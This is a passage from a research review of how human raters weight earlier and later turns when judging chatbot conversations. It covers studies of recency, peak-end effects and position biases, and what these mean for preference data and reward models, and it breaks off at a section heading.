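V(n) = a V(n−1) + (1−a) x(n)

V(n) is the impression after turn n, x(n) is the quality of that turn, and a is the share of the old impression that survives. This is the belief-adjustment equation with the current opinion as the reference point and a constant weight of 1 − a. If a is 0.7, six turns get these weights in the final impression:

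| Starting impression | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The last turn counts about six times as much as the first, and the last two together make up just over half of the judgement. The user's impression of the assistant before typing anything counts more than twice as much as the first reply.

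A person who judges this way saves effort by remembering only the current impression, but that alone doesn't cause recency. Recency arises because each new turn gets the same share of the updated impression, as if the fortieth reply were as informative about the whole conversation as the second. If the share instead fell to 1/2 on the second turn, 1/3 on the third and so on, the final impression would be a plain average of all the turns.

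The model probably makes early moments fade too much. Schlottmann notes that recency in adults' judgements is often short-lived and that a stable opinion develops alongside it, and the children's updated judgements showed both. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* provides stronger evidence against the model, because early events in its gambling tasks affected players' reported mood more than recent ones did.

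The running average also describes how people judge a series as a whole, and choosing one item from it may work differently. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, simulated a chooser who compares each new option with the current favourite and tends to stick with the favourite. In the simulation, early options gained a sizeable advantage only when the series was fairly short or this tendency was strong.

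### Fitted weights

Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, estimated the weights directly. They had 66 men rate the attractiveness of 500 photographs of women on two days about a week apart. On a third day, the men saw sequences of four photographs, rated their overall satisfaction with each sequence, and tried to remember the position of one of its photographs. Because the men had rated the photographs on earlier days, their overall judgement of a sequence couldn't influence those ratings. Such influence is a problem in several studies of the peak-end rule.

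The plain average correlated with overall ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.51 for the most attractive photograph and 0.43 for the last. Lim and colleagues then looked for the weights that fitted best:

| Weights fitted by | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, from first to last | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Attractiveness, from least to most | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

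Attractiveness affected the weights more than position did, but neither set of weights predicted ratings significantly better than the plain average. The ratio between the weights of the last and first positions corresponds to an *a* of about 0.94 in the running average. The 0.7 used above is an illustration and would greatly exaggerate the recency in these data.

In a longer task, the men viewed 100 photographs and, after every ten or so, rated everything they had seen so far. Models that used only the most recent photographs now did much better than those that used all of them. When Lim and colleagues averaged over a window of recent photographs, the best window was often about ten photographs long, which was also the usual gap between ratings. Many of the men may have been judging only what they had seen since the previous rating. Lim and colleagues attribute the clustering around ten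 to their design, so it isn't evidence of a natural memory span.

They also fitted a model in which a photograph's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each new one. Apart from its scale and the missing starting impression, this is the running average. A second version let the factor depend on how much the viewer liked the photograph, so that a striking early one could persist. If an ordinary moment keeps 70% of its weight at each step and a striking one keeps 95%, then after 20 steps the ordinary moment has less than 0.1% left and the striking one has 36%. (These percentages are illustrative.)

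The second version fitted better than the first, especially for men whose memory for position depended more on how much they liked the photograph. This relationship had a correlation of 0.95, but it was calculated over only six groups. The windowed model still fitted better overall, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.53. The window alone was nearly sufficient for 51 of the men, while the other 15 needed a mixture of both. Striking early moments may therefore often persist in some people's memory and almost never in others'.

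### Extreme outcomes

The striking photographs in that study were always attractive ones, so the study provides little evidence about striking failures. Research on gambling covers both good and bad outcomes. In a task that Ludvig and Spetch introduced in 2011, people choose repeatedly between two doors on a screen. One always gives 20 points, and the other gives 40 points or nothing with equal probability. Another pair of doors offers the same choice with losses. Players have to learn the odds from experience. They gamble more for gains than for losses, the reverse of what people usually do when they read a description of the odds.

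In *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience*, Ludvig, Madan and Spetch (2014) argue that people overweight the best and worst outcomes they have experienced. If a door pays 40 points half the time and nothing otherwise, but people treat the win as if it came up 60% of the time, the door seems worth 24 points instead of 20. The same error makes a door with a risk of loss seem worse than it is. In four experiments, Ludvig and colleagues changed the other outcomes on offer, so that the same number of points was the highest in one setting, the lowest in another and in between in a third. It had more influence when it was the highest or lowest, so the effect depends on how an outcome compares with the others in its setting rather than on its absolute size.

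In *Remembering the Best and Worst of Times* (2014), the same researchers also asked players which outcome of a risky door came to mind first. Players tended to name the extreme outcome, and those who named it more often also showed more of the bias in their choices. This correlation suggests that memory is a cause of the bias, but it can't prove it.

These results seem to conflict with another well-known finding, that people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight. They do so partly because a small sample may not include the rare outcome, and if it does, that outcome is seldom among the most recent. In the door task, the extreme outcomes came up half the time, so everyone saw them. If an assistant deletes a user's file once in a thousand sessions, most raters will never see it happen, and the few who do may give it too much weight, so the average rating could be too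 high or too low.

### Surprise

*Memory, Attention, and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2020) sets out a theory of what makes something striking. An option reminds a person of similar past experiences, which form a norm that serves as the starting point for valuing the option. The features that differ most from this norm attract attention and move the valuation furthest.

In earlier work on consumer choice, Bordalo and colleagues measured salience with functions such as |x − y| / (x + y), where x is the observed value and y is the reference value. If a user accustomed to two-second replies waits 12 seconds, the wait has a salience of 10/14, or 0.71. If a user accustomed to 50-second replies waits 60 seconds, the salience is only 10/110, or 0.09, although both users waited ten seconds longer than usual. The theory also implies that an error stands out more in an assistant that rarely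 makes one, so the same mistake could lower a reliable assistant's ratings more. The economists built the theory to explain known puzzles in economic choice and did not test it on ratings of conversations.

### What an early failure would reveal

These accounts make different predictions about a vivid failure at the start of a conversation. Suppose every other turn deserves 8 out of 10, the failure deserves 0, and the user arrives with an impression of 8:

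| Rule | Failure in turn 1 of 6 | Failure in turn 1 of 12 | Failure in turn 6 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average, a = 0.7 | 7.60 | 7.95 | 5.60 |
| Plain average | 6.67 | 7.33 | 6.67 |
| Average in which the failure counts triple | 5.00 | 6.29 | 5.00 |
| Peak-end rule, with the worst moment as the peak | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Under the running average, the early failure has almost no effect on the rating after 12 turns. Under the peak-end rule, it lowers the rating by the same amount however long the conversation continues. Triple weighting is in between, since good turns dilute the failure's effect but its position makes no difference. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the accounts by varying the failure's position and the conversation's length independently.

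Unlike these formulas, the theory of Bordalo and colleagues predicts that an old experience can regain its influence when a similar situation brings it back to mind. For example, a failure with a file in turn 1 might have little effect while the user discusses holiday plans, but matter again when the conversation returns to files.

Two complications would make such an experiment harder to interpret. A user whose file has just vanished may check everything the assistant does from then on and enjoy the later turns less. A low final rating would then partly reflect that lower enjoyment, even if the user's memory weighted all the turns equally. Researchers could detect this by asking for a rating after every turn, but judging step by step may itself produce a recency effect, as it did for Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors. Having one group rate the individual turns and another rate only the whole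 conversation would be safer, but researchers would then not know how the users who gave the overall ratings had experienced each turn.

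## Ratings given at the end of a conversation

A conversation-level rating is one judgement of a whole exchange. To learn how raters arrive at it, researchers can also collect ratings of the individual replies and check which ones predict it best. A few teams have done this with chatbots and search engines, and mostly found that ratings of later turns predict the overall rating better than ratings of earlier ones. In the most informative experiment, researchers placed the same failure at different points in a session, and it reduced trust in the chatbot about twice as much at the end as at the beginning.

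These systems were all much simpler than today's assistants. Giving extra weight to the ending is also not always a mistake, because the ending may contain the answer the user came for.

### Six-turn chats with BlenderBot

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), from Facebook AI Research, compares ways to evaluate chatbots and also examines turn weights. Crowdworkers each played a character described in two sentences and exchanged six messages with a bot. They marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they scored the bot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities. The researchers kept an average of 68 conversations and 411 ratings of single replies for each of the four bots.

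Smith and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each turn's rating contributed to the final score, and later turns generally had larger coefficients. They say only that workers "may have a recency bias", and they show the trend in a graph without reporting its size.

If the bias is real, step-by-step revision is a likelier cause than forgetting. The workers judged every reply as it arrived, the condition in which Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors showed recency. Users who rate only once might show less recency. Forgetting probably wasn't the cause, because each conversation had only six short written exchanges and took about four minutes, including the ratings. Smith and colleagues also warn, in a footnote, that collecting both kinds of rating on the same screen may have made them correlate.

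The trend could also have arisen without any bias. These chats opened with greetings, which reveal little about a bot. For every bot, workers marked between 67% and 74% of first-turn replies as engaging. By the sixth turn, the figure was 72% for the best bot and 46% for the worst. A bot also can't repeat or contradict itself until it has already said something. Even a worker with a perfect memory could therefore have had good reason to rely more on the later turns.

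The four chatbots in the study are older than ChatGPT, and they only made small talk. The largest, BlenderBot, had 2.7 billion parameters, and the weakest was trained only on Reddit posts. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people rate an assistant after an hour of help with a task such as a tax return.

### Users who spoke and outsiders who read

A user who talks to a smart speaker has no text to scroll back through, so spoken conversations should reveal more about forgetting. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) studied conversations between the public and a social chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when they stopped. Annotators later read transcripts of some of these conversations, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and gave their own overall rating. An earlier paper, *User Response and Sentiment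 Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021), reports that the annotated set had 687 conversations, averaging 11.7 turns each.

The researchers averaged the annotators' marks over each conversation and compared the result with both overall ratings. They did the same with a sentiment score that a program calculated from the user's words and tone of voice at each turn.

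| Average over all turns | Correlation with the outsider's overall rating | Correlation with the user's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's marks for the replies | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment of the user's speech | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The annotators' marks therefore account for a quarter of the variation in outsiders' ratings and less than 3% of the variation in users' ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users may have forgotten what happened earlier, while the annotators could reread the conversation. They also mention that rating scales are noisy and that transcripts omit tone of voice.

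But there would be a gap between the two groups even if every user remembered every word. The outsiders had just marked the replies themselves when they gave their overall ratings, so the same tastes influenced both numbers, whereas the users' ratings were compared with somebody else's marks. Users also knew what they had wanted from the conversation, and not all of them left a rating.

Disagreement between users and annotators about which replies were good seems a more likely main explanation than forgetting. The sentiment scores, like the annotators' marks, are averaged over the whole conversation with equal weight on every turn, yet they predict the users' ratings much better. If users had forgotten most of the conversation, no average over all of it should have predicted their ratings well. Users may still have forgotten some of it, since an average over all the turns includes the recent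 ones, which they would remember.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compares users' ratings with those of outsiders who read the transcript, both for single turns and for whole sessions. The two groups agreed more closely on single turns, so part of the disagreement arises when people combine the turns into one judgement. Memory could be responsible, but so could things that only the user experienced. In conversations where the two ratings differed by at least two points, some users said they gave a low rating because the replies were slow, a delay that someone reading the transcript doesn't experience.

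Ghazarian and colleagues (2021) also report that later turns in a dialogue have more effect on the overall score. They don't state the size of the effect or whether it applies to users, annotators or both.

### The last query in a search session

Searching the web for something complicated resembles using an assistant in that people try a query, look at the results and try again. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study in which people completed complex search tasks. Their satisfaction with the whole session correlated most strongly with their satisfaction with the last query.

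They call this a recency effect, but there may be another explanation. People tend to stop searching once they find what they need or give up, so the last query often shows whether the session succeeded. A searcher who finds the right document on the fifth attempt has good reason to be satisfied with the session.

Satisfaction with one query also depended partly on the other queries in the same session. In an extreme case, a searcher asked about the latest query would always answer with the average of everything so far. The last answer would then equal the session rating, even though every query had counted equally. The same problem could have raised the coefficients of the later turns in Smith and colleagues' regression, since earlier replies may also have influenced how their workers judged later ones.

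*Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) gives weak evidence for a different pattern. Its researchers compared several ways of combining the relevance of single answers into a score for the whole conversation. The relevance of the single best answer matched people's satisfaction most closely. Strijbosch and colleagues found something similar straight after their virtual-reality film, when the best moment was the strongest predictor. The 2021 results also hinted that earlier answers count less. But none of the scores reached 60% agreement with people's satisfaction, so they all missed much of what mattered to users.

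### Moving the failure

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by choosing where a conversation goes wrong. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, asked 257 people in the UK to complete three tasks with the chatbot of a fictitious bank. About a quarter had no trouble. For the others, the chatbot failed in the first, second or third task. It misunderstood the request, asked the participant to rephrase it, and then gave up.

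About half of the participants had more critical tasks, such as asking about an unknown transaction, and the rest had less critical ones, such as scheduling a payment. Within each half, the chatbot always failed at the same task, and only the position of that task changed. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot for each task straight after it. At the end they rated their overall trust, on a scale from 1 to 7:

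| Tasks | No failure | Failure in task 1 | Failure in task 2 | Failure in task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More critical | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Less critical | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Averaged over the two rows, an early failure lowered overall trust by 0.85 points, a middle one by 1.35 and a late one by 1.7. The difference between early and late failures is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect.

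Participants reacted about as badly to a late failure as to an earlier one when it happened. Wherever the failure occurred, their trust in the chatbot for that task averaged between 1.0 and 1.2, close to the lowest possible score, and their mood fell by similar amounts. The order effect therefore appeared only when they judged the chatbot as a whole. The correlational studies can't show this as clearly.

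The formulas from the previous section predict different losses of trust. A plain average predicts the same loss wherever the failure occurs. The peak-end rule, with the failure as the peak, predicts equal losses for the first two positions and a larger one for the last. A running average that keeps 70% of the old impression after each task predicts losses in the ratio 0.49 to 0.7 to 1. If the late failure lowers trust by 1.7 points, the early and middle failures should lower it by about 0.8 and 1.2, which is close to the observed losses. But many other curves would fit three points equally well.

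Følstad and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have recalled a recent failure more easily, or the successes after an early failure may have repaired their trust. The second explanation does not require a memory error, because a person could reasonably think that a chatbot that fails and then succeeds twice is more dependable than one that succeeds twice and then fails.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to preference data. Participants answered questions after every task, which may itself have led them to give more weight to recent tasks. The final questions were about whether they could rely on the chatbot, not how good the conversation had been. The chatbot matched each message to a list of known requests and followed a script, rather than using a language model. The participants' banking problems were imaginary.

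### Weaker evidence

In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) trained several versions of a Google Assistant feature that talks about animals. The differences between versions included the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count in training. A reward five steps ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one with a factor of 0.8, and about three-quarters with a factor of 0.95.

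Human raters held 200 conversations with each version and scored each conversation as a whole. The versions they liked best had lower discount factors, which give less weight to later rewards. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that raters are biased towards "myopic quality", meaning replies that are good in themselves but don't move the conversation forward. In a live trial, the version that raters had scored lowest did best with the public. Its conversations were about 30% longer than those of the existing system, and users thanked or praised it more often. The raters' favourite got 27% more explicit negative feedback than the existing system.

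This is a useful warning that raters and users can want different things. It is weak evidence about turn weights, because favouring replies that are good in isolation is not the same as favouring recent ones. The raters' scores also varied widely, and the versions differed in more than their discount factors.

Some researchers have begun to treat the recency effect as an established fact about chatbot ratings. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) examines conversations in which people asked language models for programming help. The logs contained no overall satisfaction scores, so student annotators assigned scores to 112 conversations by "applying the recency effect from psychology". An analysis of those scores would therefore find a recency effect because the annotators had built it in.

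In the same study, among conversations of more than four turns, 27% of the replies that failed to follow an instruction came in the last fifth of the conversation and 16% in the first fifth. Bad conversations in such data will differ from good ones mostly near the end. An analyst could easily mistake this difference for recency bias, even if the users weighted every turn equally.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much each turn counts in people's ratings of a current assistant. In the nearest recent work, *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) predicts how a particular user would rate a single reply, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) compares ratings given immediately with later ones.

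*AMEL* (2026) tested the effect of message position, but with language models as judges. Earlier messages with a positive or negative slant affected the models' judgements, whether they came at the start, at the end or throughout, and their position made no difference. A language model that replaces human raters may therefore not have the same order effects as people.

Ratings of current assistants probably show some recency effect, but its size is unknown. Results from six turns of small talk and three scripted banking tasks are a poor basis for estimating it in a long working session.

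### When unequal weights are right

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about a new prescription. Nine answers are excellent, and one gives ten times the correct dose. The average of the ten ratings would be high, but no sensible person would give the conversation that score. Or suppose a user asks the assistant to identify a piece of music from a vague description, and it guesses wrong nine times before naming the piece on the tenth turn. The user has what they came for and may not care much about the wrong guesses.

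In both cases, a careful rater with the full transcript would weight the turns unequally. A large coefficient for the last turn, or for the worst one, could therefore reflect memory bias, sound judgement or both. A reward model that learned its turn weights from the ratings would reproduce any bias along with the sound judgement.

This objection is serious for the search sessions, since the searchers' last query may have been the one that worked. It is less serious for Smith and colleagues' chats, which always stopped after six turns and had no problem to solve. It hardly affects Følstad and colleagues' experiment, where the three tasks were separate and the same one always failed. Order could legitimately affect ratings there only if participants believed the chatbot was getting better or worse.

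Whether unequal weights distort a rating depends on what the same rater would say with the whole interaction in view. Researchers can study this in at least three ways.

### Showing the transcript again

In the simplest test, raters score a conversation when it ends, then score it again with the transcript on screen. If the last turns have less influence on the second score, some of their original influence came from memory. If their influence stays the same, the raters probably intended to give them that much weight. The test also works for grave errors. If a rater sees the whole prescription conversation again and still gives it the lowest mark, that mark is not due to memory bias.

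People also change their minds for no particular reason, so the test needs a baseline for how often this happens. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Both answers were fully visible each time, so forgetting the text can't explain the other 32%.

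An experiment on whether rereading the transcript changes ratings would need a control group that scores the conversation twice without rereading it. If 40% of raters changed their verdict after rereading and 32% changed it without rereading, only the difference of eight percentage points would be due to rereading. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 560 people in each group. Comparing how much each turn influences the rating before and after rereading would be more efficient, because random changes of mind should not consistently favour the early turns.

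The transcript should also come without any commentary, because a test that pointed out errors in it would count inattention as a failure of memory. In *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), five annotators rated 100 replies with the preceding dialogue in view. They then saw a list of faults that GPT-4 had found and could revise their ratings. Most revisions were downwards, and the average correlation between each annotator and the group rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The annotators had the text in front of them from the start, so they had overlooked these faults or thought them unimportant, not forgotten them.

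The second score, given after rereading the transcript, should also come soon after the first, before the rater has had a chance to use the result. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* revised their ratings for reasons such as having run the code the model had written. If a rater tries the code before rereading the transcript, the change in the rating would reflect what they learned from trying it.

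### Shuffling independent tasks

Følstad and colleagues' design would work equally well with a current assistant. Participants could make four unrelated requests, such as translating a sentence, converting a recipe, planning a train journey and shortening an email. The experimenters would prepare the replies in advance, make one poor, and give each group the requests in a different order. Since every group sees the same four replies, raters who judge only the quality of the replies should give the same average score whatever the order.

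Some raters might still see a trend and reasonably expect an assistant that ends badly to continue badly. The experimenters could tell half the participants that a computer had chosen the order at random. If the order effect disappeared in that half, it would have come from that expectation. If it remained, memory or step-by-step revision would be a better explanation.

Small changes to the design could separate those two explanations. Leaving out the questions between tasks would show whether judging at every step causes the effect. Having participants count for half a minute before the final rating would show whether the effect depends on the last task still being in short-term memory, as better recall of the last words in a list does.

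Such an experiment would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between early and late failures as large as the one Følstad and colleagues found. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, it would need about 250 people in each group.

The turns in most long conversations can't be shuffled because each one depends on those before it. In a debugging session, for example, the fix can't come before the bug. Shuffling can show that order affects people's ratings, but not how much of the last turn's influence in a real debugging session is justified. It also can't show whether raters give too much weight to a serious error, because the error is equally serious in any position.

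### Adding a mildly good ending

The third test is based on the cold-water experiment, in which most men preferred a longer trial with a milder ending. Raters would see one of three versions of a bad conversation. The original has four poor turns. The second adds a mildly good turn in the middle, such as a correct answer to a small unrelated question, and the third adds the same turn at the end.

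The middle version is essential, because a good turn raises a plain average wherever it comes.

Suppose the poor turns are worth −3 on a scale from −5 to 5, the good turn is worth 1, and the user starts with a neutral impression of 0. The formulas then predict these ratings:

| Rule | Four poor turns | Good turn added in the middle | Good turn added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
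| Running average, a = 0.7 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Peak-end rule, with the worst moment as the peak | −3.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

If the two longer versions get the same rating, the position of the good turn doesn't matter and the raters are probably averaging. If the version with the good ending gets a higher rating, position matters. The version with the good turn in the middle also helps to distinguish the other two rules, because under the peak-end rule that turn wouldn't raise the rating.

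A harsher variant would replace the good turn with a mildly tiresome one that achieves nothing, such as a request to confirm something the user has already said. Raters who preferred that longer conversation to the original would violate dominance, like the men in the cold-water experiment, and their choice would be hard to defend as a sound judgement about the conversation.

Raters could still sincerely prefer a conversation in which the good turn comes last, so the experimenters should also let some raters keep the transcript on screen while they score. If those raters don't favor the good ending, memory probably caused the preference in the others. If they do favor it, they may simply like conversations that end well, and a reward model that gives credit for a good ending would represent their preferences accurately.

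## Thumbs and side-by-side choices made with the text on screen

Raters normally have the text on screen when they give thumbs or make side-by-side choices, whereas in a study of whole conversations, leaving the transcript on screen is a special condition. *Beyond Turing* (2019), a paper on evaluating dialogue systems, recommends thumbs partly because they collect the user's opinion immediately instead of relying on memory after the dialogue.

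Memory can still affect ratings made with the text on screen. Users give a thumbs up or down to only a few replies, probably the ones that differ most from what they have come to expect, and earlier turns may still affect their mood. Raters comparing two replies have to read one first, and those who judge many pairs in a row still have the last few in mind when they start the next. In experiments on human raters, the effects of reading order and of earlier pairs are mostly small. Users' selective clicking may distort thumbs data more, though the evidence for that is indirect.

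### Who clicks, and on what

Users give most replies neither a thumbs up nor a thumbs down. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a programming assistant at Google, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Members of the public gave ratings more often on BlenderBot 3, a later and much larger version of the chatbot that Smith and colleagues studied. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports thumbs up on 4.0% of the largest model's replies and thumbs down on about 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed a bigger set of conversations with the same chatbot. About 4.5% of replies in that set got a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 31% of users gave any feedback.

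With so few clicks, the data depends heavily on what prompts people to click. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Among those who explained why they had not given feedback, 35% hadn't known that they could, and 27% lacked the time or interest. People who don't know about the buttons are missing from the data regardless of how good the reply is, while those who lack interest may still click when a reply is very good or very bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs from Claude users, warns that such data may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic interactions, but does not measure this.

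The following example uses invented click rates to show how much this could matter. Every click in it is accurate, with thumbs down for failures and thumbs up for everything else.

| Kind of reply | Number of replies | Invented click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking success | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Ordinary, satisfactory | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| Striking failure | 500 | 6% | 30 |

Failures make up 5% of the replies but get 30% of the clicks, while the 90% of replies that are ordinary get less than half. A developer who looked only at the thumbs would see 70% approval of an assistant that satisfies its users 95% of the time. If a cheerful last line made users twice as likely to click on ordinary replies, the share of thumbs up would rise from 70% to 79% without any change in quality.

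A reward model fitted to these clicks would at least learn the right verdict on each kind of reply, although it would see relatively few ordinary ones. The trouble is worse when users disagree about the same reply. Suppose 2,000 people see a reply that satisfies 1,800 of them and annoys 200. At the same invented rates, the satisfied users give 9 thumbs up and the annoyed ones give 12 thumbs down. A reply that pleases nine people in ten then has an approval rate of 43%, and nobody has clicked insincerely. Adding more users would not help, because the two groups would keep clicking at different rates. (Statisticians call this non-response bias, and there are ways to reweight for it.)

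Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of both clicked and unclicked replies, which allows a partial check on real clicks. Their figures imply that users clicked on about 7% of the replies that crowdworkers considered bad and about 3% of those they considered good. On these figures, bad replies were about 18% of all replies but 32% of the clicked ones. This supports the idea that users over-report failures. The crowdworkers' judgments can't show whether users also over-report striking successes, because they had no category for an unusually good reply.

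The same data suggest that some clicks are inaccurate. Crowdworkers considered about half of the replies with a thumbs down to be good. They approved of 90% of the replies with a thumbs up, but also of 82.5% of those with no click, so a thumbs up added little information about quality. In the earlier report on BlenderBot 3, which tested agreement on the smaller model, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. However, crowdworkers may not know what the user wanted.

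Some evidence also suggests that people click at milder moments as well as extreme ones. The study of Cider Chat used a program to rate the sentiment of users' messages, and found extreme negativity in about 0.2% of turns and extreme positivity in about 0.03%, or roughly 80 turns in total. There were 200 clicks, so even if users had clicked on all of those turns, most clicks would have been on milder ones. But programmers may type calmly about a reply they think is terrible, so this is weak evidence about how striking the replies were.

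### Mood from earlier turns

The system records a thumbs up or down for a single reply, but the user may also be reacting to earlier ones. Someone whose code finally runs on the fifth attempt might give that reply a thumbs up out of relief, or a thumbs down for the wasted hour. Either rating would enter the training data as a judgment of the fifth reply alone.

The roughly 200 clicks in Cider Chat were clustered in only about 120 of 6,300 conversations. If clicks were scattered at random, nearly all of them would have landed in different conversations. The clustering could mean that a mood lasts for several turns, but it could equally mean that some people click a lot.

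The search and banking studies in the previous section gave different results. Searchers' satisfaction with one query depended partly on the others, which suggests carry-over, but the bank's customers reacted about equally badly to a failure wherever it came. Perhaps a bad enough failure overrides the user's existing mood, but trust ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that a bad mood could hardly have lowered them further.

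An experiment could separate the two reactions. Participants would ask an assistant two unrelated questions. Half would get a poor answer to the first, and everyone would get the same decent answer to the second. Any difference between the two groups' thumbs on the second answer would have to come from the first answer. The questions need to be unrelated because a reply that repeats a mistake the user has already pointed out really is worse. The experimenters should also count the people who don't click, since a bad mood might change how often people click as well as which thumb they choose.

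Written complaints in chat logs show that users' reactions can contain real information about a reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two language models revise replies that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. An AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with human ones.

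Before that, they had kept only the complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which a language model judged to be 47.9% of them. The rest were specific to the user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A thumbs down from that user would look the same as a thumbs down for a recipe that doesn't work.

### Which reply the rater reads first

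In a side-by-side comparison, the reply a rater reads last is freshest in memory when they choose. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether position matters. Its 530 participants, from 52 countries, chatted with four models at once in four panels for at least two minutes and then ranked them. A computer assigned the models to panels at random, so the model in each panel should have ranked first 25% of the time if position had no effect. The model in the rightmost panel ranked first 28.6% of the time, and those in the other panels between 23% and 24%. The odds of ranking a model best were 1.19 times as high in the rightmost panel as in the leftmost.

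Kirk and colleagues think people used to reading from left to right may distribute their attention unevenly across a screen. Recency is another possible explanation, since someone who reads in that direction reaches the rightmost panel last. But participants could talk to the panels in any order, and the researchers don't report whether the favourite tended to be the last one used. Participants also had to remember more than they would when comparing two single replies, because each panel held a conversation of about five turns.

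When GPT-4o ranked the same conversations in the role of each participant, it showed the opposite order effect from the participants, putting the first conversation top 33.8% of the time and the last only 15.0%. Order effects in AI judges therefore don't reliably predict even the direction of order effects in people.

The evidence from paid annotators comparing two replies is less clear. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with judgements averaging out to no preference in the rest. Excluding those ties, the second reply won 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later reply may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. The annotators had also scored each reply for helpfulness, and those scores also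 favoured the second reply (39.3% against 33.9%). Either better second replies or a recency effect on both judgements could explain this agreement, and only randomizing the order of the replies could distinguish between them.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, checked for order effects more directly by repeating 10% of the comparisons with the two replies swapped. Human evaluators were consistent more than 90% of the time, which rules out a large order effect but not a small one. If position alone decided one comparison in ten, always in favour of the second reply, and the other nine split evenly, the second reply would win 55% of the time. The 53% in Wang and colleagues' data is therefore compatible with consistency above 90%.

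If a reply wins 53% of comparisons because of its position, that corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.12 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If developers randomise the order, each reply is equally likely to get this advantage. It becomes a bias when one kind of reply usually appears in the favoured position, for example if the new model's reply is always second.

### Opening words and long answers

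Order may also matter within a reply. Lambert lists "prefix bias", the disproportionate influence of an answer's beginning on the rater's choice, among the common problems of preference data. He gives no effect size for human raters, and no published experiment appears to have measured one. The bias is plausible because first impressions matter in other settings and busy raters skim. But the opening often contains the answer itself, and in those cases the extra weight is justified.

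Researchers could test this by showing raters two versions of the same reply, one with a good sentence at the start and a clumsy one in the middle, and the other with those sentences swapped. If raters preferred the version with the good sentence first, position would be affecting their choices. This could happen because they read the whole reply but mostly remembered the start, which would be a memory bias, or because they stopped reading after the first paragraph. Recording how far each rater scrolled would help distinguish these explanations.

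Long answers ought to strain memory more than short ones. A rater can take in two 50-word replies almost at a glance, but comparing two 2,000-word reports is more like comparing two long conversations. Shah and colleagues conjecture that raters who are tired, or who struggle to evaluate the content, may fall back on the rule that longer is better. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether overloaded memory makes human raters favour longer answers.

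Kirk and colleagues' data cast doubt on memory as the main cause of the preference for longer replies. After the opening message, participants saw one reply from each of four models and picked a favourite. Every additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57, which would raise an average 25% chance to about 34%. Yet the replies averaged only 262 to 355 characters, so all four together were about as long as two or three paragraphs. If people favour longer replies even when they can easily reread everything, a preference for length in long documents is not by itself a sign that memory has failed. Some of the preference may also be reasonable, since longer replies can be more specific, and specificity was the trait that best predicted participants' ratings of whole conversations after allowing for length.

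### What the rater judged just before

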